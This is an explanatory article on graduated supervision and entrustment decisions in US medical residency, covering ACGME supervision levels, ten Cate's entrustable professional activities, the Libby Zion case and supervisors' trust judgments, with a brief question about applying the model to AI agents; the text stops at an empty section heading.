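# Graduated Supervision and Entrustment Decisions in Medical Residency, and Whether the Model Fits AI Agents

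## Residency training and its levels of supervision

Residency is the training in a specialty, such as surgery or pediatrics, that doctors complete between medical school and independent practice. Residents hold a full or provisional license and treat patients while they train. A resident in the first postgraduate year is called a PGY-1 (the older term is intern). Each resident works under an attending physician, a fully qualified doctor who supervises the resident and is responsible for the patient's care. Residents first work with a supervisor beside them, then with one on call, and later with one who reviews their care of patients only afterwards. Each step requires an entrustment decision, which is a decision to let a trainee do a given activity at a given level of supervision.

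In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the requirements for residency programs, and a review committee for each specialty may add to them. Under the requirements in force since July 1, 2026, the program director and faculty delegate authority to residents, but the attending remains "ultimately responsible for the care of the patient" (ACGME, 2026). Every physician shares responsibility for their own part in that care. Residents and faculty must also tell each patient what role they play in it.

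Residency training aims to provide excellent care both for the patients whom residents treat today and for those they will treat in future practice. ACGME states both aims at the start of its section on the working environment, but they conflict. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, describes the conflict as a paradox, which the American Medical Association quotes in *What does it mean to be supervised?* (2024). Patients deserve the best available care, which experienced clinicians provide, but trainees can gain experience only by caring for patients. Ten Cate's solution is supervision, in which someone in charge guides the work and ensures that the trainee does it correctly and safely.

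Careless entrustment puts patients at risk, but *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues) warns that holding back too much may hamper a trainee's progress toward unsupervised practice. According to *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015), safety concerns, limits on working hours and insurers that pay only for care by licensed specialists have all pushed attendings into a more dominant role. The paper accepts that this protects current patients, but raises the concern that doctors who never carry responsibility in training will first carry it the day after certification, with no supervisor to discuss the case or correct a mistake. This argument about how people learn is plausible, but it doesn't measure what happens to those doctors' patients.

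### The Libby Zion case

Much of the American debate over supervision goes back to the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student admitted to New York Hospital in March 1984. She had been ill at home for several days with a high fever and an earache. When she was admitted, she was highly agitated and had a temperature of 103.5°F, with no obvious cause. Seven hours later her temperature had reached 107.8°F, and she died. Bertrand Bell, the professor of medicine who later chaired the state's inquiry, describes the case in *Reconsideration of the New York State Laws Rationalizing the Supervision* (2003). Her attending physician never saw her. He had admitted her while on telephone call, according to a 1987 court decision available from Leagle, a legal reporting service.

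The cause of Libby Zion's death was disputed for years. The usual explanation now is serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction between an antidepressant she was taking and a painkiller she received in the hospital. A 1994 malpractice trial divided the blame equally between the hospital and Zion, who was faulted for supposedly concealing past cocaine use. In *Libby Zion*, the physician and historian Barron Lerner concluded that the admitting team had a good plan but did not realize she was getting worse. If he is right, the case exposes a weakness in any supervision that relies on residents to call for help, because they first have to notice a problem.

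A Manhattan grand jury considered a murder charge in 1986, found too little evidence for an indictment, and criticized the training system instead. By Bell's account, the jurors traced the most serious deficiencies to hospitals that let inexperienced physicians staff emergency rooms and let interns and junior residents practice without supervision. The least experienced doctors could therefore be treating the sickest patients. The jurors wanted junior residents to consult more senior physicians in person before making medical decisions. Separately, they called for limits on consecutive working hours to address fatigue.

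New York then set up a committee of physicians under Bell, usually known as the Bell Commission, to make recommendations on supervision and hours. Its report appeared in October 1987, and its recommendations became the substance of a new state hospital code, as the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) reported in *New York State Regulations To Be Implemented*. The code limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week over four weeks and no more than 24 hours in a row. It made the admitting attending principally responsible, at all times, for the care of private patients and for supervising the resident.

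Bell regarded supervision as the core of the report, but hardly anyone else discussed it. Peradotto recounts in a profile of Bell that when the findings leaked to the press, physicians objected loudly to only one passage, on the 80-hour week. Bell recalls sitting on the porch of a rented beach house on Cape Cod in the summer of 1986, looking for a number that would give residents some relief and that the medical establishment might accept, while a friend thought through the weekly schedule. When the ACGME endorsed the hour limits nationwide in 2002, Bell complained that it had not even mentioned supervision.

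Bell's complaint had some force, because a rested resident can still lack supervision. He cited the death of a man at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York who had given part of his liver to his brother. A single first-year resident had been looking after him and 36 other patients on the postoperative service. The state shut the service down for inadequate supervision, a problem the code was supposed to have fixed years before.

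At the hearings, however, a prominent internist raised a serious objection to Bell's remedy, telling the committee that senior attendings' technical skills decline from disuse, so a third- or fourth-year resident is often better equipped than the attending to help a junior in trouble. Bell replied that if this was true, patients and insurers ought to know. The current ACGME requirements accommodate both views, saying that senior residents should supervise junior ones as they progress, while the attending keeps final responsibility.

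### The three ACGME levels

ACGME now defines supervision explicitly and requires every program to use the same three-part classification. The exact wording matters because much of the argument about safety depends on where a supervisor is and when.

Direct supervision takes two forms. In the first, the supervisor is "physically present with the resident during the key portions of the patient interaction". In the second, the supervisor, the patient, or both are away from the resident, and the supervisor is "concurrently monitoring the patient care through appropriate telecommunication technology". Live video therefore counts as direct supervision, but a recording that the attending watches later does not, because the monitoring has to happen during the care. Each specialty's review committee may disallow the second form for its residents.

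Under indirect supervision, the resident works without "physical or concurrent visual or audio supervision", but the supervisor must be "immediately available to the resident for guidance" and "available to provide appropriate direct supervision". An attending who is on call by telephone, as Zion's was, meets this definition only if he answers at once and can step in to supervise directly.

The ACGME calls the remaining level Oversight. At this level, the supervisor is "available to provide review of procedures/encounters with feedback provided after care is delivered". After-the-fact review is a plainer name, since "oversight" can ordinarily mean any kind of supervision. The definition requires the supervisor to be available to review cases, but it doesn't specify what share of them the supervisor must review.

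PGY-1 residents must start under direct supervision, and specialty committees may set the conditions for moving on. The common rules set no other timetable. The level of supervision must suit the resident's training and ability and the patient's complexity and acuity (how severe and urgent the illness is). Each program must also define when a supervisor has to be physically present and which events require a resident to contact the supervisor, known as escalation triggers. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a major revision the council proposed in September 2026, keeps the three definitions and would gather such duties into a written supervision policy for each program.

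### Ten Cate's five levels

The ACGME classification describes what the supervisor is doing, while Ten Cate's scale, which dates from 2007, describes what the trainee may do. Ten Cate's scale also has levels below and above those in the ACGME classification. It applies to one entrustable professional activity (EPA) at a time. An EPA is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown the competence for it.

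Ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, describe five levels of supervision. At level 1, the trainee may observe the activity but not carry it out. At level 2, the trainee acts under direct supervision, with a supervisor in the room who is ready to take the initiative. At level 3, supervision is indirect, and the supervisor is outside the room but responds to requests and can get there quickly. At level 4, the trainee works unsupervised. At level 5, the trainee may supervise more junior learners.

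The word "unsupervised" is slightly misleading for level 4, because a supervisor still exists. Ten Cate and Taylor explain it as distant supervision only. The levels also differ from school grades, which assess past performance. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate stresses that an entrustment decision combines a judgment of ability with a right to act, and that whoever makes it accepts some risk on the patient's behalf.

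| Ten Cate's level | What the trainee may do | Nearest ACGME level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | None |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Direct supervision |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available on request | Indirect supervision |
| 4 | Act "unsupervised", with distant supervision only | Oversight (after-the-fact review) |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | None, though the ACGME wants senior residents to take this role |

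Ten Cate and colleagues equate levels 2, 3 and 4 of their scale with the three ACGME levels, which places after-the-fact review at level 4. An older version of the scale includes such review explicitly. *Simulation training for emergency skills*, a study of doctors training in intensive care, uses that version, which defines level 4 as "supervision at a distance and/or post hoc".

The ACGME's categories and the entrustment scale do not match exactly. Level 2 requires a supervisor physically in the room, so a resident whom an attending watches by live video is under direct supervision by the ACGME's definition but not at level 2 as written. Later review also occurs below level 4. Ten Cate and colleagues reproduce a finer version of the scale for medical students, which splits level 3 by how much the supervisor checks. The supervisor may be immediately available and double-check every finding,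 be immediately available and double-check only the key ones, or be available by telephone and review the findings. A resident can therefore have both a supervisor on call and a later review of the same case. The difference at level 4 is that the supervisor is no longer readily available during care.

On either scale, a resident holds a separate level for each activity, not one overall level that rises until graduation. In one ordinary shift, a second-year resident might admit a patient with pneumonia while the attending is on call, insert a central line with the attending next to her, and watch a procedure that she has never done. She would have been at three of ten Cate's levels that day without anyone promoting or demoting her.

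Ten Cate and colleagues give a sample plan for four years of training and five activities, labeled A to E. In the second half of the first year, the resident only observes C and E but performs A, B and D under direct supervision. At the start of the second year, B moves to indirect supervision and E moves to direct supervision. These levels are expectations, and a resident who has not yet shown the required competence does not advance just because the scheduled date has arrived.

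Levels can also fall. Ten Cate and Taylor describe an obstetrics resident who has earned level 4 for complex deliveries in a general hospital and then transfers to a referral center that takes only highly complex patients. She may need direct or indirect supervision again for a while, even though her skill has not changed. ACGME notes that supervision may also increase for a particular patient because of urgency or the risk of a serious safety event, however independent the resident normally is.

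### Errors and adverse events

Whether a given level of supervision is safe depends partly on whether one counts errors or adverse events, two terms that are easy to confuse. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines an error as doing something wrong, or failing to do the right thing, in a way that leads to an undesirable outcome or has significant potential to. It defines an adverse event as an injury that comes from medical care rather than from the underlying disease.

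An error and an adverse event can each occur without the other. In one of PSNet's examples, a patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. This was an adverse event without an error, because he needed the test, his doctors performed it in the standard way, and he was not at high risk of a stroke. In another example, a nurse offered a man's pills to the patient sharing his room, who saw that they were not his and handed them back. An error like this, which harms nobody, is called a near miss. *June SPS 2026* (2026), a bulletin from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, advises residents and supervisors to discuss near misses together.

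Supervision often stops an error from becoming an adverse event. An attending who spots a resident's wrong dose before the patient receives it has prevented an adverse event, but the error still occurred. A study that counts errors can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same level of supervision than a study that counts injuries. Neither count is very exact. Even highly trained reviewers reading the same patient records usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place, according to PSNet, and they may also disagree about whether it was preventable.

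An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending a prescription or changing a file. Someone has to decide which actions it may take only while a person watches, which it may take with a person on call, and which need only a later check. The question is whether people could expand an agent's autonomy the way residency programs expand a doctor's, one activity at a time as evidence accumulates.

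## Defining clinical activities and the supervision each requires

A resident may be ready to stitch a wound alone but still need a supervisor in the room to insert a central line, a catheter that runs into a large vein near the heart. A program therefore has to divide clinical work into parts before it can set the supervision for each. In 2005, Ten Cate proposed the entrustable professional activity (EPA) as the unit for dividing the work.

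### What makes an activity an EPA

Ten Cate and Taylor set several conditions for an entrustable professional activity (EPA). It has a clear beginning and end, so that the supervisor and the resident both know what the resident has taken on. Other people can observe the work and its result. Only qualified people may do it, since work open to everyone requires no permission. It must also be something a supervisor can entrust, meaning that the supervisor could sensibly ask a resident to do it tomorrow morning and then leave the room.

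Discharging a patient from the hospital meets all of these conditions. Professionalism matters at least as much but does not meet them, because it has no beginning or end and a supervisor cannot assign it or withhold permission for it. Taking a temperature is easy to observe, but it does not qualify either, because few people would think it needs a formal decision about who may do it.

Ten Cate and colleagues advise using about 20 to 30 EPAs for a whole residency program, mainly for the practical reason that each EPA needs its own observations and decision. If a program wanted ten observations per EPA, each resident would need 250 observations for 25 EPAs and 1,000 for 100. But a broad EPA can hide differences in a resident's readiness. A resident who can safely admit a patient with pneumonia may not be ready to admit one who is vomiting blood, yet an EPA for "admitting acutely ill patients"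 would assign a single level to both. A program can start residents on smaller activities and merge these into a larger EPA later, or it can write limits into the EPA's description.

American programs also use competencies and milestones, which are easy to confuse with EPAs. A competency is a person's ability. ACGME groups residents' competencies under six headings: professionalism, patient care and procedural skills, medical knowledge, practice-based learning and improvement, interpersonal and communication skills, and systems-based practice (working within the wider health system). A milestone describes one stage in the development of a competency. An EPA is a piece of work that usually draws on several competencies at once. For example, inserting a central line takes manual skill, knowledge of anatomy, the ability to explain the risks to a frightened patient, and the honesty to stop after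 failed attempts and call someone.

ACGME does not base its supervision rules on EPAs. It requires the program director to evaluate each resident's abilities by specific criteria, "guided by the Milestones". But a good rating for general procedural skill is not enough to decide whether a resident may insert a central line tonight with the attending at home. Programs that use EPAs have to work out for themselves how Milestones ratings translate into decisions about specific activities.

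### A full description

A title alone is too vague to define a clinical activity, so Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a full description with eight parts. The following example shows how a program might complete them for placing a central line, though each program would set its own details.

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Title | Inserting a non-emergency central line in an adult |
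| Specification and limits | Starts with checking that the patient needs the line and obtaining consent. Includes insertion under ultrasound and confirming the position. Ends with the written record. Excludes children, patients with serious clotting problems and lines during resuscitation. |
| Risks if it goes wrong | Puncture of an artery, a collapsed lung, air in the bloodstream, infection, a guidewire left in the vein |
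| Main competencies | Patient care and procedural skills, medical knowledge, communication, professionalism |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Anatomy of the neck and groin, sterile technique, use of ultrasound, practice on a simulator, readiness to stop and ask for help |
| Sources of information on progress | Direct observation by several supervisors, simulator results, the resident's procedure log, complications, comments from nurses |
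| Expected level at each stage | Direct supervision in the first year, and indirect supervision from the second year if the resident has met the standard |
| Expiry | The permission lapses if the resident inserts no central lines for 12 months |

Much of this EPA's safety comes from its limits. A resident's permission for it doesn't extend to children or to patients whose blood will not clot, even though the hand movements are much the same. The permission has an expiry date because a resident can lose a skill without anyone noticing, especially after a long rotation in a department that seldom uses it.

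The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, introduced a national set of 18 entrustable professional activities (EPAs) for general surgery in July 2023. Most cover a condition, such as gallbladder disease, an inguinal hernia or appendicitis. Others cover a type of service, such as the first assessment of an injured patient or a consultation for another department. Supervisors rate residents on four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and readiness for practice.

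An EPA for gallbladder disease covers the decision to operate, the operation and the care afterwards. A resident may be much further along in one phase than in another, so supervisors rate the phases separately. The set of 18 EPAs is slightly smaller than ten Cate and colleagues recommend. None of them is specific to placing a central line, so a surgery program still needs a more detailed list of procedures for day-to-day supervision.

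### How a program sets the permitted levels

ACGME's current supervision rules (6.5 to 6.11) leave most of that list to the program. The program director, who knows the resident's record, decides on the usual level of supervision in consultation with the clinical competency committee, the faculty group that reviews each resident's progress. The attending knows the patient and must delegate parts of the care according to that patient's needs and the resident's skills.

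In effect, the director sets the usual level of supervision, and the attending can require closer supervision for a particular patient. ACGME expects the usual level to change as the resident gains experience, even for the same condition or procedure. The rules also require supervision assignments to last long enough for faculty to assess a resident's knowledge and skills; an attending who has just met a resident has little basis for delegating.

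The common rules fix the level of supervision only for new PGY-1 residents, who must start under direct supervision, and specialties apply this rule differently. ACGME's *General Surgery including FAQs* (2026) requires the supervisor to be physically present, because its definition of direct supervision excludes live video. Each surgery program must list the tasks that PGY-1 residents may do only under direct supervision until they have demonstrated competence. The program director defines competence, and the program must record each demonstration. In practice, this is close to an EPA system, since residents move to less supervision one task at a time, based on documented evidence.

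ACGME's *Internal Medicine* (2026) keeps the video option but adds a condition for hospital wards. Even after a PGY-1 resident on a ward progresses to indirect supervision, a supervising physician must be "immediately available to be physically present", so an attending who can only give advice by telephone from home would not qualify. No PGY-1 resident in any specialty may take call from home at the start of the year, because ACGME considers adequate supervision impossible in that arrangement. However, a specialty's review committee may set conditions for moving to indirect supervision before the year ends.

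ACGME requires each resident to know the limits of their own authority and the circumstances in which they may act with "conditional independence", its term for progressive responsibility with defined oversight. ACGME classes this requirement as an outcome, which means a measurable attribute of the residents themselves. A program with an excellent written policy on limits and escalation triggers could therefore still fail the requirement if its residents could not describe what they may do alone.

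### What hospitals write down

Ochsner (2024), a health system in Louisiana, applies these rules in a table of supervision levels for surgical residents. Residents place central and arterial lines under direct supervision until they reach a required number of each, then under indirect supervision. Residents in all five years may drain an abscess or stitch a laceration under indirect supervision, but they need direct supervision to biopsy a skin lesion. They may take a history, obtain informed consent and order laboratory tests with only after-the-fact review.

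A list like this is quick to use at two in the morning, but its entries depend on the task, and sometimes on how many times the resident has done it, rather than on the patient. The attending still has to consider the patient's complexity and acuity. The entries that allow after-the-fact review also cover PGY-1 residents without mentioning an initial period of direct supervision, so the program has to apply ACGME's rule separately. The required number is also a weak measure if it reflects only how often the resident has done the procedure and not how well.

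Another surgery program's *Supervision Policy* divides PGY-1 residents' tasks into those that need direct supervision until the resident is competent and those that do not. The second group includes assessing patients before an operation, managing them afterwards, transferring and discharging them, and simple procedures such as placing a urinary catheter. Residents know to alert a more senior resident or an attending for tasks in the first group.

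Grouping tasks by how technical they are can be misleading, though. Discharging a patient is not a technical procedure, but a resident who sends home someone with an undiagnosed infection may do more harm than one who needs three attempts to place a catheter. Unlike a bare list of tasks, an EPA description includes the risks of failure, so a program has to consider them before it assigns a supervision level.

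### The revision proposed in 2026

ACGME now proposes to make programs bring these decisions together. ACGME posted a major revision of the common requirements on September 8, 2026 and invited comments until October 23. The proposed effective date is July 1, 2028. The written policy that each program would have to follow must cover all patient care activities, and ACGME lists four things that it must define:

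- how the program assesses whether residents are ready to act with conditional independence and to supervise junior residents
- the responsibility of supervising clinicians to delegate parts of care according to the patient's needs and the resident's skill
- how and when residents must communicate with the supervising clinician about the patient's complexity and acuity, including any change in the patient's status
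- the circumstances and procedures that require direct supervision

Most of this already exists as separate rules, but the differences in wording could matter. Programs must currently define when a supervisor has to be physically present. The new policy would have to define when direct supervision is necessary, and direct supervision can be by live video if the specialty allows it. A program could then allow live video in some situations where it now has to require a supervisor's physical presence.

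The third element is stricter than the current rule because it expressly includes changes in a patient's status, when a plan the attending approved hours earlier may no longer be right. The current rule requires only guidelines on "circumstances and events".

The revision also appears to drop the national rule that PGY-1 residents start under direct supervision. The rule is missing from the new definitions, and ACGME has not marked it as moved elsewhere, as it has for the rules around it. Each specialty's review committee can still describe when PGY-1 residents may progress to indirect supervision, which makes little sense unless they begin under direct supervision, so ACGME may still expect them to. But if the final text matches the proposal, no national rule would require it, and the protection for a new doctor's first patients would depend on the specialty committee and the program. The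 rule that supervision assignments must last long enough to assess a resident seems to disappear in the same way.

The proposed guidance would also change the rule that residents must know the limits of their authority. It would make the program responsible for ensuring that they do, and the policy would have to define the process for assessing readiness instead of stating the requirement itself. This division of responsibility is reasonable, since a new resident can hardly know limits that nobody has explained. It would still be a loss if reviewers came to check the document more often than they asked residents about their limits.

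ACGME's proposed guidance suggests several ways to decide when a resident is ready. A program might require a set number of simulations before a resident attempts a procedure on a patient, or a set number of successful supervised procedures before indirect supervision. It might also monitor case logs, patient outcomes, faculty comments, and assessments by the resident and by colleagues. Counting only successful procedures is better than counting all of them, though someone still has to define success. The guidance also asks programs to consider how other members of the team will learn what each resident may do. A nurse who knows that a resident needs supervision for a central line can object before the procedure starts.

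Review committees could also decide whether non-physicians may supervise residents. ACGME gives the example of a clinical psychologist who leads a smoking cessation clinic, but it expects physicians to continue to provide the vast majority of supervision.

### What Medicare pays for

Money also determines where attendings spend their time. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities, has rules on when an attending may charge for a service that a resident helped to deliver, though these rules don't determine what a resident may do.

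To bill Medicare for a service, the attending must generally be present for its key portion, and the medical record must show this. In a major operation, the attending must be there for the critical parts and immediately available for the rest. ACGME's definition of direct supervision uses a similar phrase, but it does not determine billing. ACGME's rules allow a senior resident to insert a central line at night under indirect supervision, but an attending who stayed at home cannot bill Medicare for the procedure. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to supervise some residents more closely than the residents' ability requires. The incentive is much weaker for work that earns no separate fee, such as checking on a patient overnight, even though that work can be just as dangerous.

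The primary care exception relaxes the rule for routine visits in certain teaching clinics. The attending may bill for a visit of low or moderate complexity without seeing the patient if the resident has completed more than six months of training. The attending may supervise no more than four residents at a time, must be immediately available, must have no other duties, and must review each case during the visit or immediately afterwards. The exception is a small system of graduated supervision, but it bases supervision on time in training and the type of visit, and requires no evidence that the particular resident is competent.

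Medicare and ACGME differ most on video supervision. Medicare generally counts virtual presence only when the visit itself takes place by telehealth or the training site is in a rural area, and it requires live video as well as sound. If a resident examines a patient in person at a city hospital while the attending watches on a screen, the supervision may satisfy ACGME but still not support a Medicare fee.

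### A worked example

An internal medicine program that combined these rules might produce the table below. "New" means a PGY-1 resident in the first months, and "senior" means a third-year resident whom the program has approved for the activity. The levels are examples that a real program would adjust to its own patients and staff.

| Activity | New resident | Senior resident | What would tighten supervision |
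|---|---|---|---|
| Central line | Direct supervision, with the supervisor in the room | Indirect supervision | A clotting problem, an unstable patient, a failed attempt, an unfamiliar site or device |
| Night admission | Direct supervision at first, then indirect supervision with someone who can come to the bedside immediately | Indirect supervision, with the attending on call and a review in the morning | Falling blood pressure or oxygen, new confusion, a possible move to intensive care, an uncertain diagnosis |
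| Routine clinic visit | Direct supervision at first, then indirect supervision with the attending in the clinic | After-the-fact review, with the attending on site if the clinic bills under the primary care exception | A serious new symptom, a high-risk drug, a visit that turns out to be complex |

In the clinic row, clinical and financial rules can lead to different supervision levels for the same visit. By the middle of the first year, a capable resident might be ready to see a patient with well-controlled blood pressure while the attending waits down the hall. But if the resident has not yet completed six months of training, the attending must join the key portion of the visit to bill Medicare for it. A senior resident might need only a review at the end of the day, but to bill Medicare, the clinic must keep an attending nearby and review the case sooner.

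The other two rows can apply to one patient within a few hours. Suppose a senior resident admits a man with pneumonia at midnight, while the attending is on call at home. At three o'clock the patient's blood pressure falls and he becomes confused. The resident has to call the attending, because the patient's condition has changed and he may need intensive care. His treatment requires a central line, which she can normally insert under indirect supervision. However, his blood tests show a serious clotting problem, so she needs a supervisor beside her, either the attending or another qualified doctor already in the hospital.

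The patient's condition has moved the resident from indirect to direct supervision, although her ability and record have not changed since midnight. The table can have this effect only if she reads the blood test, recognizes what it means and stops before she picks up the needle.

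## Deciding on the spot how much to trust a resident

Even when a program has written supervision levels, the attending on duty must decide on the spot whether to stay in the room for a particular patient and task. Medical educators call this ad hoc entrustment, and attendings do it all day, often without noticing. Ten Cate and colleagues point out that such a decision need not set a precedent, so an attending who lets a resident work alone tonight can still choose to supervise the same task tomorrow. Summative entrustment, by contrast, is a formal and lasting decision, usually made by a committee.

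### From an opinion of the resident to a level of supervision

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) breaks the decision into steps. It starts from a model by the organizational psychologist Roger Mayer, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A supervisor who leaves the room is vulnerable in this sense because something may go wrong that she could have prevented by staying.

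The supervisor first judges whether the resident can do the task, has the patient's interests at heart and will report truthfully what he found. This judgment and her general readiness to trust people determine how willing she is to entrust the task to him. She then weighs that willingness against the risks of the case, which depend on factors such as how complicated the patient is, how urgent the problem is and how much help is nearby. If the risk seems greater than her trust, she stays or takes over. What happens next changes her view of the resident for the next decision.

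Holzhausen and colleagues give the example of a senior medical student who takes a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content to hear the student's summary afterwards. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, overlooking one detail could mean missing a heart attack, and the supervisor would have good reason to sit in.

The model separates a supervisor's intention to trust a resident from the act of reducing supervision, because one can happen without the other. A supervisor may leave an inexperienced resident with an urgent task only because nobody else is available. The amount of supervision a resident receives is therefore imperfect evidence of how much the supervisor trusts them.

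Ten Cate and colleagues sort the influences on the decision into five groups:

| Group | Examples of what can change the decision |
|---|---|
| Resident | Competence, reliability, honesty, willingness to ask for help, self-confidence |
| Supervisor | Clinical and teaching experience, general readiness to rely on others, past cases in which a trainee's mistake led to serious harm |
| Relationship | How long and how closely the two have worked together, whether they expect the same things of each other |
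| Context | Staffing, time of day, competing tasks, legal requirements |
| Task | Complexity, urgency, risk to the patient, how often the task comes up |

Only the first row is entirely about the resident.

### The same resident with two patients

Suppose a second-year resident has to drain fluid from around a patient's lung by passing a needle between the ribs. The attending has watched her do this four times in the past month. Once, she could not find a safe pocket of fluid on the ultrasound, so she put the needle down and asked him to look. Her program normally allows her to do the procedure under indirect supervision.

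The first patient is sitting up, slightly short of breath, and needs no extra oxygen. The pocket of fluid is large, her clotting is normal, and the attending is on the same ward. If the needle punctures her lung, part of it may collapse, but she has some reserve and the team will probably have time to notice and treat the collapse. The attending tells the resident to go ahead and to call him if the ultrasound view is poor.

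The second patient has the same amount of fluid but is on a ventilator, needs a lot of oxygen and has falling blood pressure. If the needle punctures his lung, the ventilator can force air through the hole into his chest, and the pressure can stop his circulation within minutes. The attending comes to the bedside and stays, so the resident is now under direct supervision.

The resident may be about as likely to make an error in either case, but the second patient could die of a complication that the first would probably survive, and the team would have far less time to correct it. Recording the second decision as a loss of trust in the resident would therefore be a mistake.

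Supervisors do seem to reason like this, at least when answering a survey. *Faculty Decision Making in Ad Hoc Entrustment of Pediatric Critical Care Fellows* reports a 2020 survey of US faculty, with responses from 178 faculty members at 30 institutions. It used 16 short cases about fellows, doctors who have finished residency and are training in a subspecialty. The cases varied in the patient's acuity, the task, the fellow's training level and the supervisor's relationship with the fellow. Acuity, task and relationship each had a significant effect on the level of supervision faculty chose, but the paper reports no such effect for training level.

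The researchers found no interaction between these influences, and so no sign that the patient's condition mattered less when the supervisor knew the fellow well. Senior doctors in an emergency department described a stricter rule in *Bridging the gap*. If a patient was unstable or critically ill, they supervised a first-year doctor closely or took over, however well they knew the doctor. Both findings are believable, since a fellow has several more years of training than a first-year doctor.

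The faculty in the survey were also cautious. In 61% of the cases, they chose either to supervise the trainee directly or to let the trainee only observe. They chose direct supervision in 24% of the cases about final-year fellows. These were written cases, though, and an attending with three other sick patients might choose differently.

### What supervisors look for in a resident

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, studied how supervisors judge whether a trainee is ready to work independently. They watched 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours and briefly interviewed 65 people. They then held 36 longer interviews in which they showed short video cases. Supervisors considered four qualities:

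- knowledge and skill
- discernment of limitations, or knowing where one's ability ends
- truthfulness
- conscientiousness, or doing thoroughly what one has agreed to do

Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors relied on cues in the trainees' language. This is understandable, because an attending hears a resident describe many more patients than she can watch the resident examine. But relying on these cues favors residents who speak well, so a hesitant resident with good judgment may get less trust than a fluent one with worse judgment.

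Later studies produced longer, less tidy lists, one with 24 qualities. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, combined ten studies from 2008 to 2018 and reduced the lists to five qualities, with the mnemonic "A RICH". Agency means acting without waiting for a prompt, for example by checking on a patient or proposing a plan. Reliability means conscientious, predictable work. Integrity covers truthfulness and putting the patient's interests first. Capability is the skill to do the task in varied circumstances, including awareness of the whole situation. Humility means knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from correction.

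Four of the five qualities extend Kennedy's list, and the fifth, agency, is new to it. Ten Cate and Chen found agency scattered through the earlier studies under other headings. Supervisors trusted residents who volunteered a mistake more than those who admitted it only when asked, and they preferred to be called early rather than urgently after something had gone wrong.

These studies are good evidence of what supervisors value but much weaker evidence that supervisors are right, because asking attendings whom they trust does not show whether the residents they trust harm fewer patients. Ten Cate and Chen also chose the studies they considered most important, and ten Cate had worked on some of them.

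There is nevertheless a sound argument for giving honesty and humility as much weight as skill. Once the supervisor leaves the room, most of what she knows about the patient comes from the resident. If he reports a normal abdomen without examining it, she will base her advice on a made-up finding, and her expertise can't correct for that. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, argue that humility is what distinguishes trust in trainees from trust in general. The supervisor can still step in, but she relies on the resident to recognize when she should.

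Recognizing difficulty and calling for help in time can matter more than skill. In a hypothetical example, two residents each do 100 procedures alone. The first gets into difficulty six times, and on five of those occasions recognizes it in time and calls the supervisor. The second is more skillful and gets into difficulty only three times, but never calls. If a timely call always lets the supervisor correct the problem, the first resident leaves one patient with an uncorrected problem and the second leaves three. The first resident's advantage disappears if the supervisor can't arrive in time. A resident who calls about everything isn't ready for indirect supervision either.

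Honesty and humility are harder to observe than skill, because an attending can ask a resident to demonstrate a procedure but may never learn of a mistake the resident doesn't report. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest checking a sample of what residents report and reviewing what happened during night shifts. For example, an attending might ask a few patients about their allergies again and compare the answers with the resident's notes.

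Supervisors may also give too much weight to confidence. Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, found that faculty were more likely to entrust residents who were assertive and confident in a patient's initial care. Residents do need enough confidence to act. But they often hesitate to call for help because they feel ashamed or fear being a burden, and an attending who trusts confident residents more gives them another reason to hide their doubts.

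### Credentials, first impressions and shared experience

Ten Cate and colleagues use the term presumptive trust for confidence based only on credentials, such as a degree or a colleague's recommendation. Initial trust comes from first impressions. Grounded trust requires long experience with the resident and enough observation to support the decision.

First impressions are risky because they affect how a supervisor sees later work. A resident who gives a polished first presentation may get the benefit of the doubt for weeks. A bad start can create tension that makes the resident perform worse, which seems to confirm the first impression.

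*Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* (Cianciolo and Kegg, 2013) describes an imaginary case. An emergency physician is responsible for a 65-year-old man with abdominal pain and has to decide how much to leave to a second-year orthopedic resident he has never worked with. His colleagues find her professional but doubt that she can handle patients who have no diagnosis yet. He has also regretted trusting residents from other specialties before. He therefore follows up with the patient sooner and more thoroughly than he would with a resident he knew.

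That is a reasonable decision on the first day. But later in the rotation, when she has improved, he still supervises her just as closely. She concludes that nothing she does will change his mind and stops trying to get the most out of the rotation. He was cautious at first because he lacked information about her, but he didn't adjust once he had it. Cianciolo and Kegg propose an exercise in which faculty judge a resident's readiness from background information, watch a video of the resident at work and then judge again. If a physician's two judgments never differ, he is probably not using what he sees in the video.

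Schedules can prevent grounded trust from developing. *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* found that new supervisors often supervised more and trusted less at first, then relaxed as they got to know a trainee. Short rotations and heavy workloads often interrupted this process. Sharing information between rotations would help, but some jurisdictions forbid it because a bad report could prejudice the next supervisor. Ten Cate and colleagues see some merit in that concern but favor sharing, because otherwise each new supervisor starts with no information about the trainee.

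### How much depends on the supervisor

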